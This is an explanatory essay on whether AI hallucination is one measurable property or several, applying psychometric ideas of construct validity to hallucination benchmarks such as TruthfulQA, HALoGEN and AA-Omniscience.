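# Is AI hallucination one measurable property or several separate failures?

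## What it means for hallucination to be one property

A language model, the program behind a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude, hallucinates when it makes a fluent statement that is false or unsupported. Testing firms publish hallucination rates for these models, and engineers report reducing those rates, as if hallucination were a single quantity like temperature. Psychologists in the 1950s worked out how to ask whether traits such as anxiety and intelligence are single measurable quantities, and the same question applies to hallucination.

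Four examples of wrong answers show why someone might doubt that hallucination is one property. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports three of them, collected in May 2025. When asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, the model DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten trials. The right answer is one, which anybody can see from the question, so this is a plain falsehood. The same model was asked for the birthday of Adam Kalai, who co-wrote the paper, and told to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all in the wrong season. This error shows ignorance, because the model lacked the fact and answered anyway. Three chatbots asked for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation gave three different titles, none of them real, which is fabrication. The fourth example is hypothetical. A model warns a user that cracking their knuckles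 will cause arthritis, repeating a popular belief that is common in the text it learned from. This is an imitative misconception. TruthfulQA, a benchmark (a fixed set of questions with a rule for scoring the answers), uses questions chosen to draw out such errors, as *Is Imagination Derived from Hallucination?* (2026) describes.

The borders between these failures are blurry and take some work to draw, since the chatbots that invented a dissertation title also didn't know the real one. The practical question is whether a reader could use a model's single hallucination score to predict how it would do on the letter count, the birthday, the dissertation and the knuckles.

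### How the word widened

The word "hallucination" originally had little to do with truth. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces it to research on machine translation, where it meant a translation detached from the source sentence. Researchers in automatic summarization then used it for any part of a summary that the source document did not support, even if that part was correct. They later separated "intrinsic" hallucinations, which contradict the source, from "extrinsic" ones, which the source neither supports nor contradicts.

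Chatbots often answer without a source document. As they spread, people began checking answers against facts about the world instead, and "hallucination" came to mean fluent content that is factually wrong. The term now also covers errors by AI agents that act over many steps, such as trying to click a "Submit" button on a page that doesn't have one.

Whether an answer counts as a hallucination can depend on whether the word is used in its older or newer sense. Liu and colleagues imagine a model that reads a passage that says Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. When asked where Holmes lives, the model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarization researcher could call that reply a hallucination because it departs from the passage, while a researcher who studies factual question answering could call it true.

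One proposed definition is wide enough to cover every case. It requires the designer of a test to state a reference world that settles what is true, the part of that world the model can see, and a rule for conflicts between sources. A model then hallucinates if its output contains at least one claim that is false in the reference world. This definition is useful because the designer has to state what the answers are checked against, but it doesn't settle whether hallucination is one property. "Injury" also has a single definition that covers both burns and broken bones, but knowing how often workers at a factory get burned may tell us little about how often they break bones.

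Liu and colleagues more or less accept this. They expect that a model could become more faithful to documents while getting worse on facts, because the two tests use different reference worlds. They also want to reserve the word "hallucination" for mistaken beliefs about the world, excluding cases where a model has signs of its own uncertainty but has learned to sound confident. But Kalai and colleagues centre their account on guessing under uncertainty, and the formal definition can't separate a guess from a mistaken belief because it covers only claims in the output.

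### Constructs and measures

Answering this question requires evidence about how the failures behave, and the tools for that come from psychological testing. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) defined a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". Psychologists can't observe anxiety directly, for example, so they infer it from measures such as questionnaires, sweating palms and the opinions of friends.

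Their own worked example is a hypothetical questionnaire, test X, that is supposed to measure proneness to anxiety. Correlation expresses how closely two measures rise and fall together, from 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (perfect agreement), and is negative when one rises as the other falls. Test X correlates .50 with how much a student's palms sweat on hearing of a failed exam, .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of the student's tenseness, and .68 with an established anxiety scale. It barely correlates with social class and career aims, which suggests that it isn't measuring academic ambition, another trait that could make students sweat over exams.

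*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) made the names for both halves of that argument standard. Convergent validity is agreement among different measures of the same supposed construct. Discriminant validity is the finding that measures of different constructs agree less. Campbell and Fiske insisted on discriminant validity because people tend to forget it. They wrote, "One cannot define without implying distinctions," and a test can fail by agreeing too well with tests of something else.

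The first requirement is reliability, the share of the variation in a score that would recur if someone repeated the measurement. A questionnaire that ranks students one way on Monday and another way on Tuesday can't correlate strongly with any other measure. Under the standard assumption of random error, two tests with reliabilities of .5 will correlate at only about .5 even if they measure the same thing. So a weak correlation between two hallucination benchmarks may mean only that both are noisy.

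Agreement between tests can also mislead, because the method of testing affects the score. Campbell and Fiske treated every test as a combination of a trait and a method. In a 1934 study of schoolchildren that they reanalysed, classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at .74, but their ratings of courtesy correlated at only .13 with courtesy scores from a word-association test. The high figure came mostly from the rating procedure, presumably because popular children got good marks for everything. Hallucination benchmarks that share a multiple-choice format or the same AI grader are open to this kind of method effect.

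Campbell and Fiske proposed the multitrait-multimethod matrix, a table of correlations in which several traits are each measured by several methods. Measures of the same trait by different methods must correlate substantially, and more strongly than measures of different traits do. Preferably, this holds even when the measures of different traits share a method. Campbell and Fiske found that tests of individual differences often failed this stricter comparison.

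The same reasoning applies to AI, with models in place of people and benchmarks in place of psychological tests. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) does this for 56 benchmarks and 53 models. It notes that psychologists can often compare a new test with one that has already been validated, whereas few if any AI benchmarks have been. If two benchmarks with the same label disagree, one may be faulty, or both may be sound but rest on different ideas of what the label means. Cronbach and Meehl similarly warned psychologists that a lower correlation than expected between two tests does not show whether the fault lies in one test, the other, or the construct.

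A vague concept can still become a precise one. Cronbach and Meehl's example was temperature, which began as the observation that some things feel hotter than others. Mercury columns agreed roughly with touch but proved more regular, and physics eventually explained why. People no longer check thermometers against touch. "Hallucination" may be at the stage temperature was at when people judged it by touch, and research could end up refining the concept or splitting it into several.

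### A common cause or a sum of parts

Correlations test for a particular kind of property, one that produces the scores. In the usual notation, the score on measure *i* is

*y*ᵢ = λᵢη + εᵢ

where η (eta) is the hidden property, λᵢ (lambda) is how strongly that measure responds to it, and εᵢ (epsilon) is everything else that affects the score, including error. If η changes, all the measures tend to shift together. That is why they should correlate, and why dropping one of several good measures does little harm.

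Many useful scores don't work like this. The best-known example is the Apgar score, which Virginia Apgar proposed in 1952 for newborn babies. A doctor or midwife gives 0, 1 or 2 points for each of five signs (heart rate, breathing, muscle tone, response to stimulation and colour) and adds them up. According to *Newborn clinical condition assessment using infrared thermography*, the score is used to assess the baby immediately, record its condition and, if the score stays low, signal that the baby may need closer watching. Differences between the signs can also be informative. According to *The Apgar score and race*, Apgar thought colour reflected breathing and heart rate after a delay, so poor colour alongside good breathing and a good heart rate meant the baby was recovering.

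The arithmetic of such an index runs the other way:

*C* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ

Here the total *C* is a weighted sum of the parts *x*, with weights *w* that somebody chose. Bollen and Bauldry (2011), in *Three Cs in Measurement Models*, call this a composite, a combination made for convenience whose parts need not share a concept. They distinguish it from an intermediate case, where the parts cause a hidden state, as divorce and job loss cause stress. Avila, Stinson and colleagues (2015), in *A critical review of scoring options for clinical measurement tools*, explain that the parts of an index may correlate positively, negatively or not at all. Removing one can change what the total means. Doctors judge such a score by other standards. Fava, Sonino and Guidi (2025), in *Measuring clinical findings*, ask whether it separates groups of patients who really differ and whether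 it detects the effects of treatment.

The parts of an index can also correlate strongly, so correlations can't prove that a common cause exists. *Indexing vs. Measuring* discusses a scale of functional independence for patients, with items such as bathing, walking and climbing stairs. The scale fits a single-dimension statistical model reasonably well. The article still treats it as an index, because helping a patient walk and bathe makes the patient more independent, so the causation runs from the items to the total. Settling the direction of cause requires changing one thing and seeing what else changes.

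### Four possible verdicts

These ideas leave four possible answers to whether hallucination is one property, and each predicts different evidence. Below, "general ability" means the single dimension along which models' scores on most capability benchmarks rise and fall together.

| Verdict | Scores for the four failures, compared across models | The same scores with general ability held constant | Further evidence to expect |
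|---|---|---|---|
| One distinct property | Correlate well, whatever the format or grader | Still correlate | A change to the underlying cause shifts all four failures |
| General ability under another name | Correlate well | Correlation mostly disappears | The hallucination score adds almost nothing to an ordinary capability score |
| Several properties | Correlate weakly, or only within clusters | Separate clusters or unrelated scores | A fix for one failure leaves another alone or makes it worse |
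| A useful index | Any pattern | Any pattern | The total predicts something people care about, such as how often users end up misled |

Of the possible findings, general ability is the one most easily mistaken for the discovery of a distinct hallucination property. Psychology has a well-known precedent. In 1936 R. L. Thorndike examined a test of "social intelligence" alongside a test of general mental alertness, and Campbell and Fiske later rearranged part of the data. Three social subtests, on remembering names and faces, sense of humour and recognising mental states, correlated with one another at .23 to .31 and with the mental alertness subtests at .29 to .48. Since the social subtests were related at least as strongly to mental alertness as to each other, the data gave no reason to believe that social intelligence was a separate thing.

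The danger is probably greater with language models because they differ so much in size. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) shows that the standard statistical methods for inferring hidden abilities from benchmark scores tend to pick up a proxy for model size instead. If bigger models know more facts, repeat fewer myths and count letters better, scores on hallucination benchmarks will correlate even if the failures have nothing else in common.

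Hallucination could be several properties without being four separate ones. For example, ignorance and fabrication might vary together while misconceptions vary independently. Someone choosing a chatbot for a law firm may still reasonably want an index that adds up unrelated faults, but the total wouldn't measure the strength of a single tendency inside the model.

### Across models and across responses

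Researchers can look for a single property across models or across responses, and it is easy to confuse the two kinds of evidence. Across models, they ask whether the models that often invent citations also often repeat myths. Each model contributes one score per benchmark, so the evidence is a set of correlations over perhaps a few dozen models. Across responses, they ask whether a single detector, a method that scores how likely an individual response is to be a hallucination, can catch every kind. This evidence comes from individual answers, and researchers can gather thousands from one model.

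Measures of hallucination could easily agree across models without agreeing across responses. Suppose developers who take accuracy seriously work on every failure at once. Their models will do well on all the benchmarks and careless developers' models will do badly, so the scores will correlate. Yet one common type of detector, which flags answers in which the model shows low confidence, might catch a guessed birthday, where three attempts gave three dates, and miss a myth that the model may repeat the same way every time. Alansari and Luqman (2025) report in their survey, *Large Language Models Hallucination*, that such detectors often miss high-confidence errors and that it is hard for a single approach to do well in all circumstances.

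Different kinds of hallucination can also be uncorrelated across models even if they all leave the same trace in each model's internal activity, so that one detector catches them all. One developer might have trained its model to decline questions about obscure people, while another concentrated on reducing invented citations. The two models would then rank differently on benchmarks for these two failures, and the correlation across models could be close to zero. Correlations across models describe how models differ, which depends partly on what their developers worked on.

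### How often benchmarks say what they measure

Each of these tests assumes that a benchmark's builders can say what it is for. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) checked how often that is true. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, published up to 2024. Keywords, an AI screening step and 29 expert reviewers narrowed these to 445 that introduced a language-model benchmark.

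Of the 445, 78.2% defined what they meant to measure, but the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested. In 61.2% of cases it was treated as a composite of several abilities, and in 36.5% as a single whole. Just over half (53.4%) offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and even an argument that the tasks were realistic counted as evidence. Only 35.2% compared their results with another benchmark for something similar, which is the minimum needed to judge convergence. When comparing models, 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty.

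The percentages are less reliable than their decimals suggest. Two reviewers independently coded a sample of 46 papers, and their agreement averaged .524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also covers benchmarks of every kind, from reasoning to code, so it gives no separate figure for hallucination. But the meaning of "hallucination" has shifted so often that there is little reason to expect hallucination benchmarks to be better defined than the rest.

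## Defining the failures so that they can be told apart

Before correlating two failures, researchers have to decide which wrong answers count as each. The table gives a working definition of each of the four failures, an observation that would establish it, and one that would rule it out. For comparison, it also includes unfaithfulness, the older, document-based sense of hallucination.

| Failure | Definition | What establishes it | What rules it out |
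|---|---|---|---|
| Falsehood | An asserted answer that is untrue, whatever caused it | A trusted reference contradicts the answer | The reference agrees, or the model declined to answer |
| Ignorance | The model lacks the fact and answers anyway | The right answer never appears, however people ask | The model reliably gives the right answer in some other setting |
| Imitative misconception | A false answer given because it is common in the human text the model learned from | The belief is common in human text, and the answer survives rewording of the question | The belief is rare in such text, or the model does just as badly on similar questions that involve no myth |
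| Fabrication | The invention of something that does not exist | A search of a complete register finds no such paper, court case or software package | The thing exists, even if it is the wrong answer |
| Unfaithfulness | A statement that a supplied source contradicts or does not support | Comparison with the source | The source supports the statement, even if the statement is false |

Some of these tests are much harder to run than others. A tester can check for a falsehood with a good reference book, but establishing ignorance means showing that the model never gives the right answer, however it is asked. No tester can try every way of asking.

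### How the categories overlap

The four failures differ in what they describe. Falsehood describes an answer, and a reader can check it without knowing anything about the model. Ignorance describes the model, since two models may give the same wrong answer when only one of them lacks the fact. Imitative misconception is about where an answer came from, and fabrication is about whether the thing the answer refers to exists.

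One answer can therefore belong to several categories. Most misconceptions and fabrications are also falsehoods. An answer given in ignorance can still be true, because a model that guesses birthdays will be right about once in 365 tries.

This overlap creates correlations that say nothing about a shared cause. Suppose a benchmark's score *T* counts all false answers. It is the sum of errors on myth questions, *M*, and errors on unrelated questions, *R*. Suppose also that *M* and *R* vary equally across models and are uncorrelated. Then

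*r*(*M*, *T*) = SD(*M*) / SD(*T*) = 1/√2 ≈ .71

where SD is the standard deviation, a measure of spread. The "falsehood" score correlates at .71 with the "misconception" score even though repeating myths has nothing to do with the other errors. That is slightly higher than the correlation between Cronbach and Meehl's imaginary questionnaire and the established anxiety scale.

A fair test needs sets of items that don't overlap. The falsehood set should contain questions with no popular wrong answer, on facts the model demonstrably has, and the misconception questions should appear nowhere else. Some existing benchmarks share questions. *HALoGEN* (Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,780 prompts to test whether models invent scientific references, and 817 of them are built from questions in TruthfulQA, the benchmark of popular misconceptions. Each of the 817 asks for papers that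 support one of TruthfulQA's wrong answers. A model that recognises the myth and declines will do well on both benchmarks, so their scores may correlate partly because of the shared questions.

### Misconceptions and the TruthfulQA questions

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) introduced the idea of an imitative misconception in *TruthfulQA*. They called it an imitative falsehood, meaning a false answer that is highly likely given the text a model trained on. They contrasted it with an arithmetic error. When asked for 1241 × 123, OpenAI's GPT-3 answered 14812, which is off by a factor of ten. Human text doesn't make that answer likely, so the model had failed to learn multiplication. Lin and colleagues expected larger models, which predict text better, to make fewer errors of this sort and to repeat more myths.

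To build the benchmark, they wrote questions that some people would get wrong and tried them on the largest GPT-3 model, which has 175 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They discarded the questions it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They then used that experience to write another 380 without trying them on the model. The resulting 817 questions cover 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracy theories.

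A human participant with internet access gave true answers to 94% of a sample of 250 questions. The best model, GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, scored 58% on the full set. With the standard prompt, the share of true answers fell from 37.0% for the smallest GPT-3 to 20.4% for the largest. For example, when asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest model answered, "You smash a mirror," while the largest said you would have seven years of bad luck.

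The mirror example also points to a problem with the finding. Lin and colleagues counted an answer as truthful if it avoided saying anything false, so "No comment" passed. The smallest GPT-3 gave an informative answer 72.7% of the time and the largest 97.6%. The smallest gave an answer that was both true and informative 14.2% of the time and the largest 18.2%. At both sizes, then, about 19% of informative answers were true, and much of the decline in truthfulness came from larger models giving informative answers more often. But larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version, which left no room for vague answers. In GPT-Neo/J, an open family similar to GPT-3, the largest model scored 12% below the smallest.

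Lin and colleagues also checked whether odd wording was causing the models' errors. They changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, and larger models did better on these controls. Paraphrasing the original questions barely changed the scores. Larger GPT-Neo/J models also did worse on the original questions, although the researchers had filtered those questions only against GPT-3. This is decent evidence that many of the errors were imitative, though the researchers said they couldn't rule out weaknesses related to the meaning of the questions.

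The decline with size did not last. Lin and colleagues added results for newer models, including OpenAI's InstructGPT, which was trained on human preferences, and DeepMind's Gopher, whose training text leaned towards scientific sources. Among the largest of these, scores rose with size again, but so slowly that a straight-line projection gave an InstructGPT with 10²⁰ parameters only 48% on the multiple-choice task. Lin and colleagues correctly expected faster progress. *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, by the benchmark's creators, reported in early 2025 that the highest scorers were often the most capable models overall, and that scores seemed to improve with size even for base models, which have not had the further training that turns them into assistants. It explained a TruthfulQA score as a product of background knowledge and a "truthful orientation", which that further training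 strengthens.

Amin (2026), in *Lying Is Just a Phase*, looked for the turning point in 63 base models from 16 families. In most families, TruthfulQA scores first fell and then rose as models grew, but size clearly isn't the only influence. The turn came at about 0.12 billion parameters in one family and 7 billion in another, and two families trained on carefully selected data showed no fall at all. Some of these estimates are shaky (the 7-billion figure rests on three models). GPT-3's truthfulness in 2021 was still falling at 175 billion parameters.

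The choice of models can therefore determine whether a correlation between failures is positive or negative. Across eight models in the Pythia family, which Amin studied most closely, TruthfulQA scores correlated at −.989 with scores on a test of commonsense sentence completion. Among larger models from several families, the correlation was positive.

TruthfulQA also has problems as a benchmark, so a high score is now weak evidence that a model avoids misconceptions. In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) consider it saturated because its questions have entered training data, and they found mistakes in its answer key. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could score 79.6% on the multiple-choice version with the question hidden. These problems don't affect the definition of an imitative misconception.

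### Telling ignorance from error

A wrong answer alone can't show whether the model had the fact. In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) therefore tested for knowledge first, then tried to cause an error. They used three small open models (Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B) and two standard sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and Natural Questions.

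To test knowledge, Simhi and colleagues asked the model each question six times after three worked examples. One attempt took the model's most likely answer, and the other five allowed some randomness. They counted the model as knowing the fact if all six responses contained the right answer, and as not knowing it if none did. They left out questions with mixed results, so their findings describe only clear cases.

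They then asked the known questions again with different prompts. One told the model to be "entirely factual and precise". Another made a similar request in the voice of an invented character. A third described a weak student called Bob who needed only half marks to pass, and included some typos. The harshest put three other questions with wrong answers before the real question, for example saying that H is the symbol for helium.

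| Prompt | Errors on known facts, TriviaQA | Errors on known facts, Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Request for factual answers | 4.0–5.3% | 8.2–11.9% |
| Invented character | 4.1–5.9% | 9.0–12.6% |
| Bob's exam | 4.2–6.4% | 9.0–13.9% |
| Three wrong answers first | 10.6–18.3% | 15.7–23.5% |

The ranges cover the three models. Even a plain request for accuracy made them get some facts wrong that they had just got right six times out of six. Llama, for instance, had correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but named the Arctic fox when told to be factual.

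The two groups of errors also responded differently when Simhi and colleagues added an instruction to be factual "regardless of any issues in the text". The instruction corrected 9% to 51% of errors on known facts, depending on the model, questions and prompt, but only 0.8% to 3.2% of errors from ignorance. Some success on known facts was to be expected, because a question counted as known only if the model could answer it correctly under some prompt. The low correction rate for the other errors supports the ignorance label, since it suggests that the models had little knowledge to recover.

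A question can't be labeled "ignorance" for all models, though, because models know different things. For pairs of models, Simhi and colleagues divided the number of questions both knew by the number that at least one knew. The result was about .8 on TriviaQA and .6 on Natural Questions. The same calculation for errors on facts that both models knew gave only .1 to .36. A benchmark meant to measure ignorance therefore has to test each model's knowledge separately, or it will count some errors on facts a model knows as ignorance.

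Six failures may not prove ignorance either. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, with a much more generous check for whether a fact was stored at all. They gave the model the original passage, cut off just before the answer, and asked it either to continue the text or to answer a question about it. With *g*(*q*) as the share of correct responses to prompt *q* over eight attempts (leaving out the few they could not grade), their definitions were:

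- encoded: *g*(*q*) > 0.5 for at least one of the two passage prompts
- known: *g*(*q*) > 0.5 for all four ordinary questions, two of which ask for the fact in reverse

By this standard, GPT-5 and Gemini-3 had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, yet without step-by-step reasoning they failed to recall 25% to 33%. Across the models, reasoning before answering recovered 40% to 65% of facts that were encoded but not directly known.

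Part of that gap comes from the definitions, because one success is enough to count a fact as "encoded" and one failure is enough to stop it counting as "known". The facts also came from Wikipedia, which developers are especially likely to include in training data. Even so, when a leading model gets a well-documented fact wrong, that is poor evidence that the fact is missing from the model. A researcher's birthday is less well documented, and DeepSeek-V3's three wrong dates for Adam Kalai's still look like ignorance.

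Recent models also make errors that have little to do with missing facts. For *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) wrote biographies that fitted two similar scientists, then added a detail that excluded one of them. In their example, a physicist who "did not formulate the theory of special relativity" could be Enrico Fermi but not Albert Einstein, and a model may still say Einstein because the theory and the name so often appear together. Eight configurations of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models had error rates from 2.5% to 37.2% on 2,925 questions. In many cases the model answered correctly when asked about the relevant facts separately.

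A model can give a wrong answer with high certainty whether or not it has the right one stored, so *HACK* (2025) classifies hallucinations by certainty as well as by knowledge.

### Tracing errors back to the training text

Prompting can show which questions a model can answer, but not why it gave a particular wrong answer. Ravichander and colleagues looked for the source of wrong answers in the training text. They began with 10,923 prompts for nine tasks and about 150,000 responses from 14 models. They used software to split each response into small checkable claims and compare each claim with a reference, such as Python's package index for software packages or the original article for summaries.

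They then sorted errors into three types. In Type A, the training text contained the correct fact. In Type B, it contained the incorrect fact, or a fact that the model took out of context. In Type C, it contained neither the correct fact nor the incorrect one. The results differed sharply between tasks.

| Task | GPT-4's error rate | Apparent source of errors in the models they traced |
|---|---|---|
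| Importing Python packages | 4% of packages | 38–72% of the nonexistent package names were in the training text (Type B) |
| Yes-or-no questions, some about senators' colleges | 86% | For senators, the correct college was commonly in the training text (Type A) |
| Describing meetings between people whose lives never overlapped | 0% of requests | The two names rarely shared a document, so few errors were Type B |
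| Summarising news articles | 3% of statements | 83% misrepresented the article and 17% added outside information |

These models date from 2024 or earlier, so their error rates are weak evidence about current models. The differences in origin are more useful. The same type of hallucination does not dominate everywhere, as it should if hallucination had one source in the training text.

The package results also show a weakness in the usual test for fabrication. Ravichander and colleagues counted a package as hallucinated if Python's index didn't list it. Some of the missing names were `your_module` and `my_class`, which look like placeholders for the user to replace. Another was `rest_framework`, a real module that the index lists under a different name. The researchers also searched the training text for a sample of the names and found abandoned packages, parts of other packages and files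 from private projects. A model that reproduces one of these names has copied a real name into the wrong place rather than invented one.

The three types also don't match the four failures neatly. A package name copied from someone's project is Type B, but it isn't a popular misconception. Type A doesn't rule out ignorance, because a model can train on a fact without learning it. An error can also be both Type A and Type B. The paper's example is Barack Obama's birthplace, since training text may contain both news reports that he was born in Hawaii and conspiracy sites' claims that he was born in Kenya.

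Only one of the eight models in the package study, OLMo, had public training data, so for the others Ravichander and colleagues searched public collections of web text that probably resemble what the developers used. The counts are also small, since the 72% figure is 21 names out of 29. Finding a false statement in the training text also doesn't prove that the model got it from there.

### What the published taxonomies merge

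Researchers usually classify hallucinations with broader schemes, which merge the four failures in different ways. The oldest scheme divides hallucinations into intrinsic and extrinsic by comparing the output with a source document. This works for summaries, but when the user supplies no document, the output has nothing to contradict, and all four failures count as extrinsic.

Authors don't agree on how to apply the terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic." In an example from Alansari and Luqman, a model names Charles Dickens as the author of *Pride and Prejudice*. They call this error intrinsic because it contradicts the reference answer. Bang and colleagues reserve "intrinsic" for conflicts with the user's input, which would make the same error extrinsic.

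Another common scheme, from a 2023 survey by Huang and colleagues, separates factuality from faithfulness. As Alansari and Luqman describe it, factuality errors include contradictions, such as giving the wrong capital of Saudi Arabia, and fabrications, such as naming the first person to travel to Mars. The scheme does identify fabrication, but "factual contradiction" covers a wrong capital whether the model lacked the fact, slipped, or repeated a common mistake. Plain falsehoods also appear in both categories. Alansari and Luqman classify the answer 50 to 5 + 5 × 5 as a faithfulness error, specifically a logical inconsistency, although the answer is false.

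Bang and colleagues define a hallucination as output that is inconsistent with the user's input or the training data, regardless of whether it is factually accurate. A description of Storyhouse, a Hong Kong bookshop that doesn't exist, is a hallucination under this definition. A model whose training ended in September 2023 might say that the latest Summer Olympics were in Tokyo. After the 2024 Paris games that answer is false, but it is not a hallucination because it matches what the model learned. Nor is it a hallucination to repeat a popular myth that appears in the training data, so they class TruthfulQA as a test of factuality.

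This is probably the cleanest of the schemes, and it gives a principled reason to expect misconceptions to behave differently from fabrications. But it is hard to apply because outsiders can rarely search a model's training data. Bang and colleagues therefore use Wikipedia as a stand-in and assume that the developers included it.

The most inclusive definition appears in Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*. Cossio lists incorrect facts and fabricated entities separately, but also repeats a formal definition from earlier work on whether hallucination is inevitable. It assumes a function *f* that gives the one correct output for every input *s*. A model *h* hallucinates if, at every stage of training *i*, there is some input for which

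*h*ᵢ(*s*) ≠ *f*(*s*)

All four failures meet this condition, and so does "I don't know", unless *f* gives that as the correct output. A definition that counts abstention as hallucination may suit a proof about the limits of computation, but it doesn't help tell the failures apart.

| Scheme | What it merges | What it separates |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic and extrinsic, judged against a document | All four failures, when there is no document | Contradictions of a source |
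| Factuality and faithfulness | Ignorance, misconceptions and many other falsehoods | Fabrication and most unfaithfulness |
| Bang and colleagues | Ignorance, fabrication and errors on learned facts | Misconceptions found in the training data |
| Ravichander and colleagues | Ignorance with other errors, in Types A and C | Errors with a source in the training text |
| Simhi and colleagues | Misconceptions and fabrications, which can fall on either side | Ignorance |

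None of these schemes includes all the distinctions needed to test for the four failures. Even a score for "extrinsic hallucination" or "factuality" combines more than one of them.

### Sorting one wrong answer

Simhi and colleagues asked Mistral-7B which ocean contains the Java Trench. It knew the answer, the Indian Ocean, but when the prompt asked for factual answers it said the Pacific. Five questions are enough to classify this error:

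1. Did the user supply a source? No, so unfaithfulness doesn't apply.
2. Did the model assert something untrue? Yes, so the answer is a falsehood.
3. Does the thing it named exist? The Pacific does, so this isn't fabrication.
4. Does the model give the right answer in another setting? Yes, six times out of six, so this isn't ignorance.
5. Is the wrong answer a common belief that survives a change of wording? It disappeared under the plain prompt, so there is no sign of an imitative misconception.

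That leaves a plain falsehood. Other answers fit more than one label. The invented titles for Kalai's dissertation, for example, count as falsehood, fabrication and probably ignorance. A benchmark builder can handle this overlap by deciding in advance which label takes priority.

The procedure fails for a model whose answer is always that knuckle cracking causes arthritis. It never gives the right answer, so it fails the knowledge test and counts as ignorant. But its answer is also a popular belief and stays the same when the question is reworded, so it counts as a misconception too. The model may never have learned that the belief is a myth, or it may have learned this and still repeat the myth every time. Asking what medical studies have found might produce the correct answer, which would rule out ignorance. If it doesn't, both explanations remain possible. Telling them apart would then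 require retraining the model without the myth and checking whether the right answer appears, which few people outside the developer could do.

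## Choosing the benchmarks and scoring the answers

A hallucination rate is the number of bad answers divided by a total. That total may be all the questions, only those the model tried, only those it did not answer correctly, or the separate claims in a long reply. Hallucination rates from two benchmarks can therefore measure different things, and anyone who correlates them needs to know how each was calculated.

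### A working set

No benchmark covers all the failures, so a study has to combine several. SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in 2024, is a well-known set of short factual questions. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder set built by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. HalluLens, by Bang and colleagues, adds long answers and questions about things that don't exist. HalluHard uses whole conversations and checks the model's citations (The Decoder, *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often*). The company Vectara measures unfaithfulness with a public leaderboard of models that summarise documents. For invented references, a study can use the task in HALoGEN, without the prompts built from TruthfulQA.

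| Test | Failure it targets | Answer format | Grader | Treatment of "I don't know" | Bottom of the headline fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | Falsehood and ignorance together | Short answer | AI model | Its own grade, "not attempted" | All questions, or attempted ones |
| AA-Omniscience | Answering in ignorance | Short answer | AI model | Neutral, and the prompt invites it | Answers that are not correct |
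| HalluLens, short | Errors on Wikipedia facts | Short answer | AI model | A fault, with its own score | Attempted questions |
| HalluLens, long | Falsehood in long answers | Essay | AI model | A fault, with its own score | Claims in the essay |
| HalluLens, invented things | Fabrication | Free text | AI model | The right response | All questions |
| HalluHard | Fabricated and misused sources | Three-turn conversation | Check of each citation | A side experiment covers it | Cases checked |
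| Vectara leaderboard | Unfaithfulness | Summary | Trained classifier | Separate score | Summaries written |
| HALoGEN references | Fabrication | List of papers | Search of an index | Separate score | References given |

The set has two gaps. Its only test of imitative misconceptions, TruthfulQA, is no longer useful, and none of the benchmarks separates plain falsehood from ignorance. The short HalluLens questions come closest because they are drawn from Wikipedia, but a researcher would still have to run a knowledge check like that of Simhi and colleagues first to get a clean falsehood score.

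SimpleQA also has little room left to distinguish between models that can search the web. GPT-5 Thinking with search scored 95.1%, according to The Decoder, and about 3% of the benchmark's reference answers are probably wrong. Once every model scores in the nineties, the remaining differences are mostly noise and errors in the answer key, so SimpleQA is more useful here with search turned off.

### How AA-Omniscience works

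At its launch in November 2025, AA-Omniscience had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains, including law, health and software engineering. An agent running on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, then rewrote or dropped the bad ones. For instance, a question about which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law has many possible answers, so the agent narrowed it to a Privy Council case decided in 2020. Jackson and colleagues also tried the questions on models from several companies to make sure the final set was hard.

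The models answer from memory, without search. The prompt asks for the answer alone and tells the model to be clear if it doesn't know, since "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer". A second AI model, originally Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, then gives each reply one of four grades. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, and the right answer is 24.8 million Btu per short ton:

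- **Correct:** "24.8"
- **Partially correct:** "25", which is accurate but not detailed enough
- **Incorrect:** "28.0"
- **Not attempted:** a reply that the model isn't certain of the value

With *c*, *p*, *i* and *a* as the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and abstaining answers, the three scores are:

accuracy = *c* / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

hallucination rate = *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*)

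Omniscience Index = 100 × (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers as a share of all responses that were not correct, including abstentions and partial answers. The index runs from −100 to 100 and subtracts a point for each wrong answer. Artificial Analysis (2025) justified the penalty by arguing that scoring only correct answers encourages models, and the companies training them, to attempt every question. A model that abstained from every question would score 0, which would have put it fourth among the 36 models at launch, but even the most cautious model attempted 42% of the questions.

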